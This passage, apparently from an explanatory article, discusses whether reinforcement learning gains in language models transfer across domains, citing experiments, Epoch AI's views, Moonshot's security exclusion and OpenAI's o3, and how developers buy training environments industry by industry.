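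Transfer between domains could well be stronger in larger models. A larger model has read more, so more domains would be familiar to it, as mathematics was to Qwen. The Guru experiments provide some evidence for this. The smaller original model caught up with its trained version on AIME problems after enough attempts, but the larger one never did, which suggests that training taught the larger model more. Epoch AI considers it possible that reinforcement learning has passed a threshold beyond which models are "getting better at everything all at once", but also that they are still bad at tasks far from their training, especially tasks that are hard to check.

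Evidence from large models is scarce because developers rarely publish what happens when they leave a domain out of training. Moonshot reported leaving out security, and most of the gain in hacking remained, but security is closely related to the coding tasks that were still in training. OpenAI's o3 outperformed the company's specialist programming system without a hand-built strategy, but OpenAI had still put effort into o3's programming. Neither case shows whether training on code would improve a model's tax advice or interior design.

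Developers buy training environments industry by industry, which suggests they don't expect training in one domain to improve work in others enough. But these purchases could be worthwhile even if transfer were strong. If general training raised a model's score on a valuable task from 20 to 80 percent, a developer might still pay a great deal for another 15 points.

Epoch AI points out that even in the contingent world, models could keep improving in every domain as long as developers can afford data and computing power for each one. Progress would look general from outside, but a domain that nobody paid for would fall behind.
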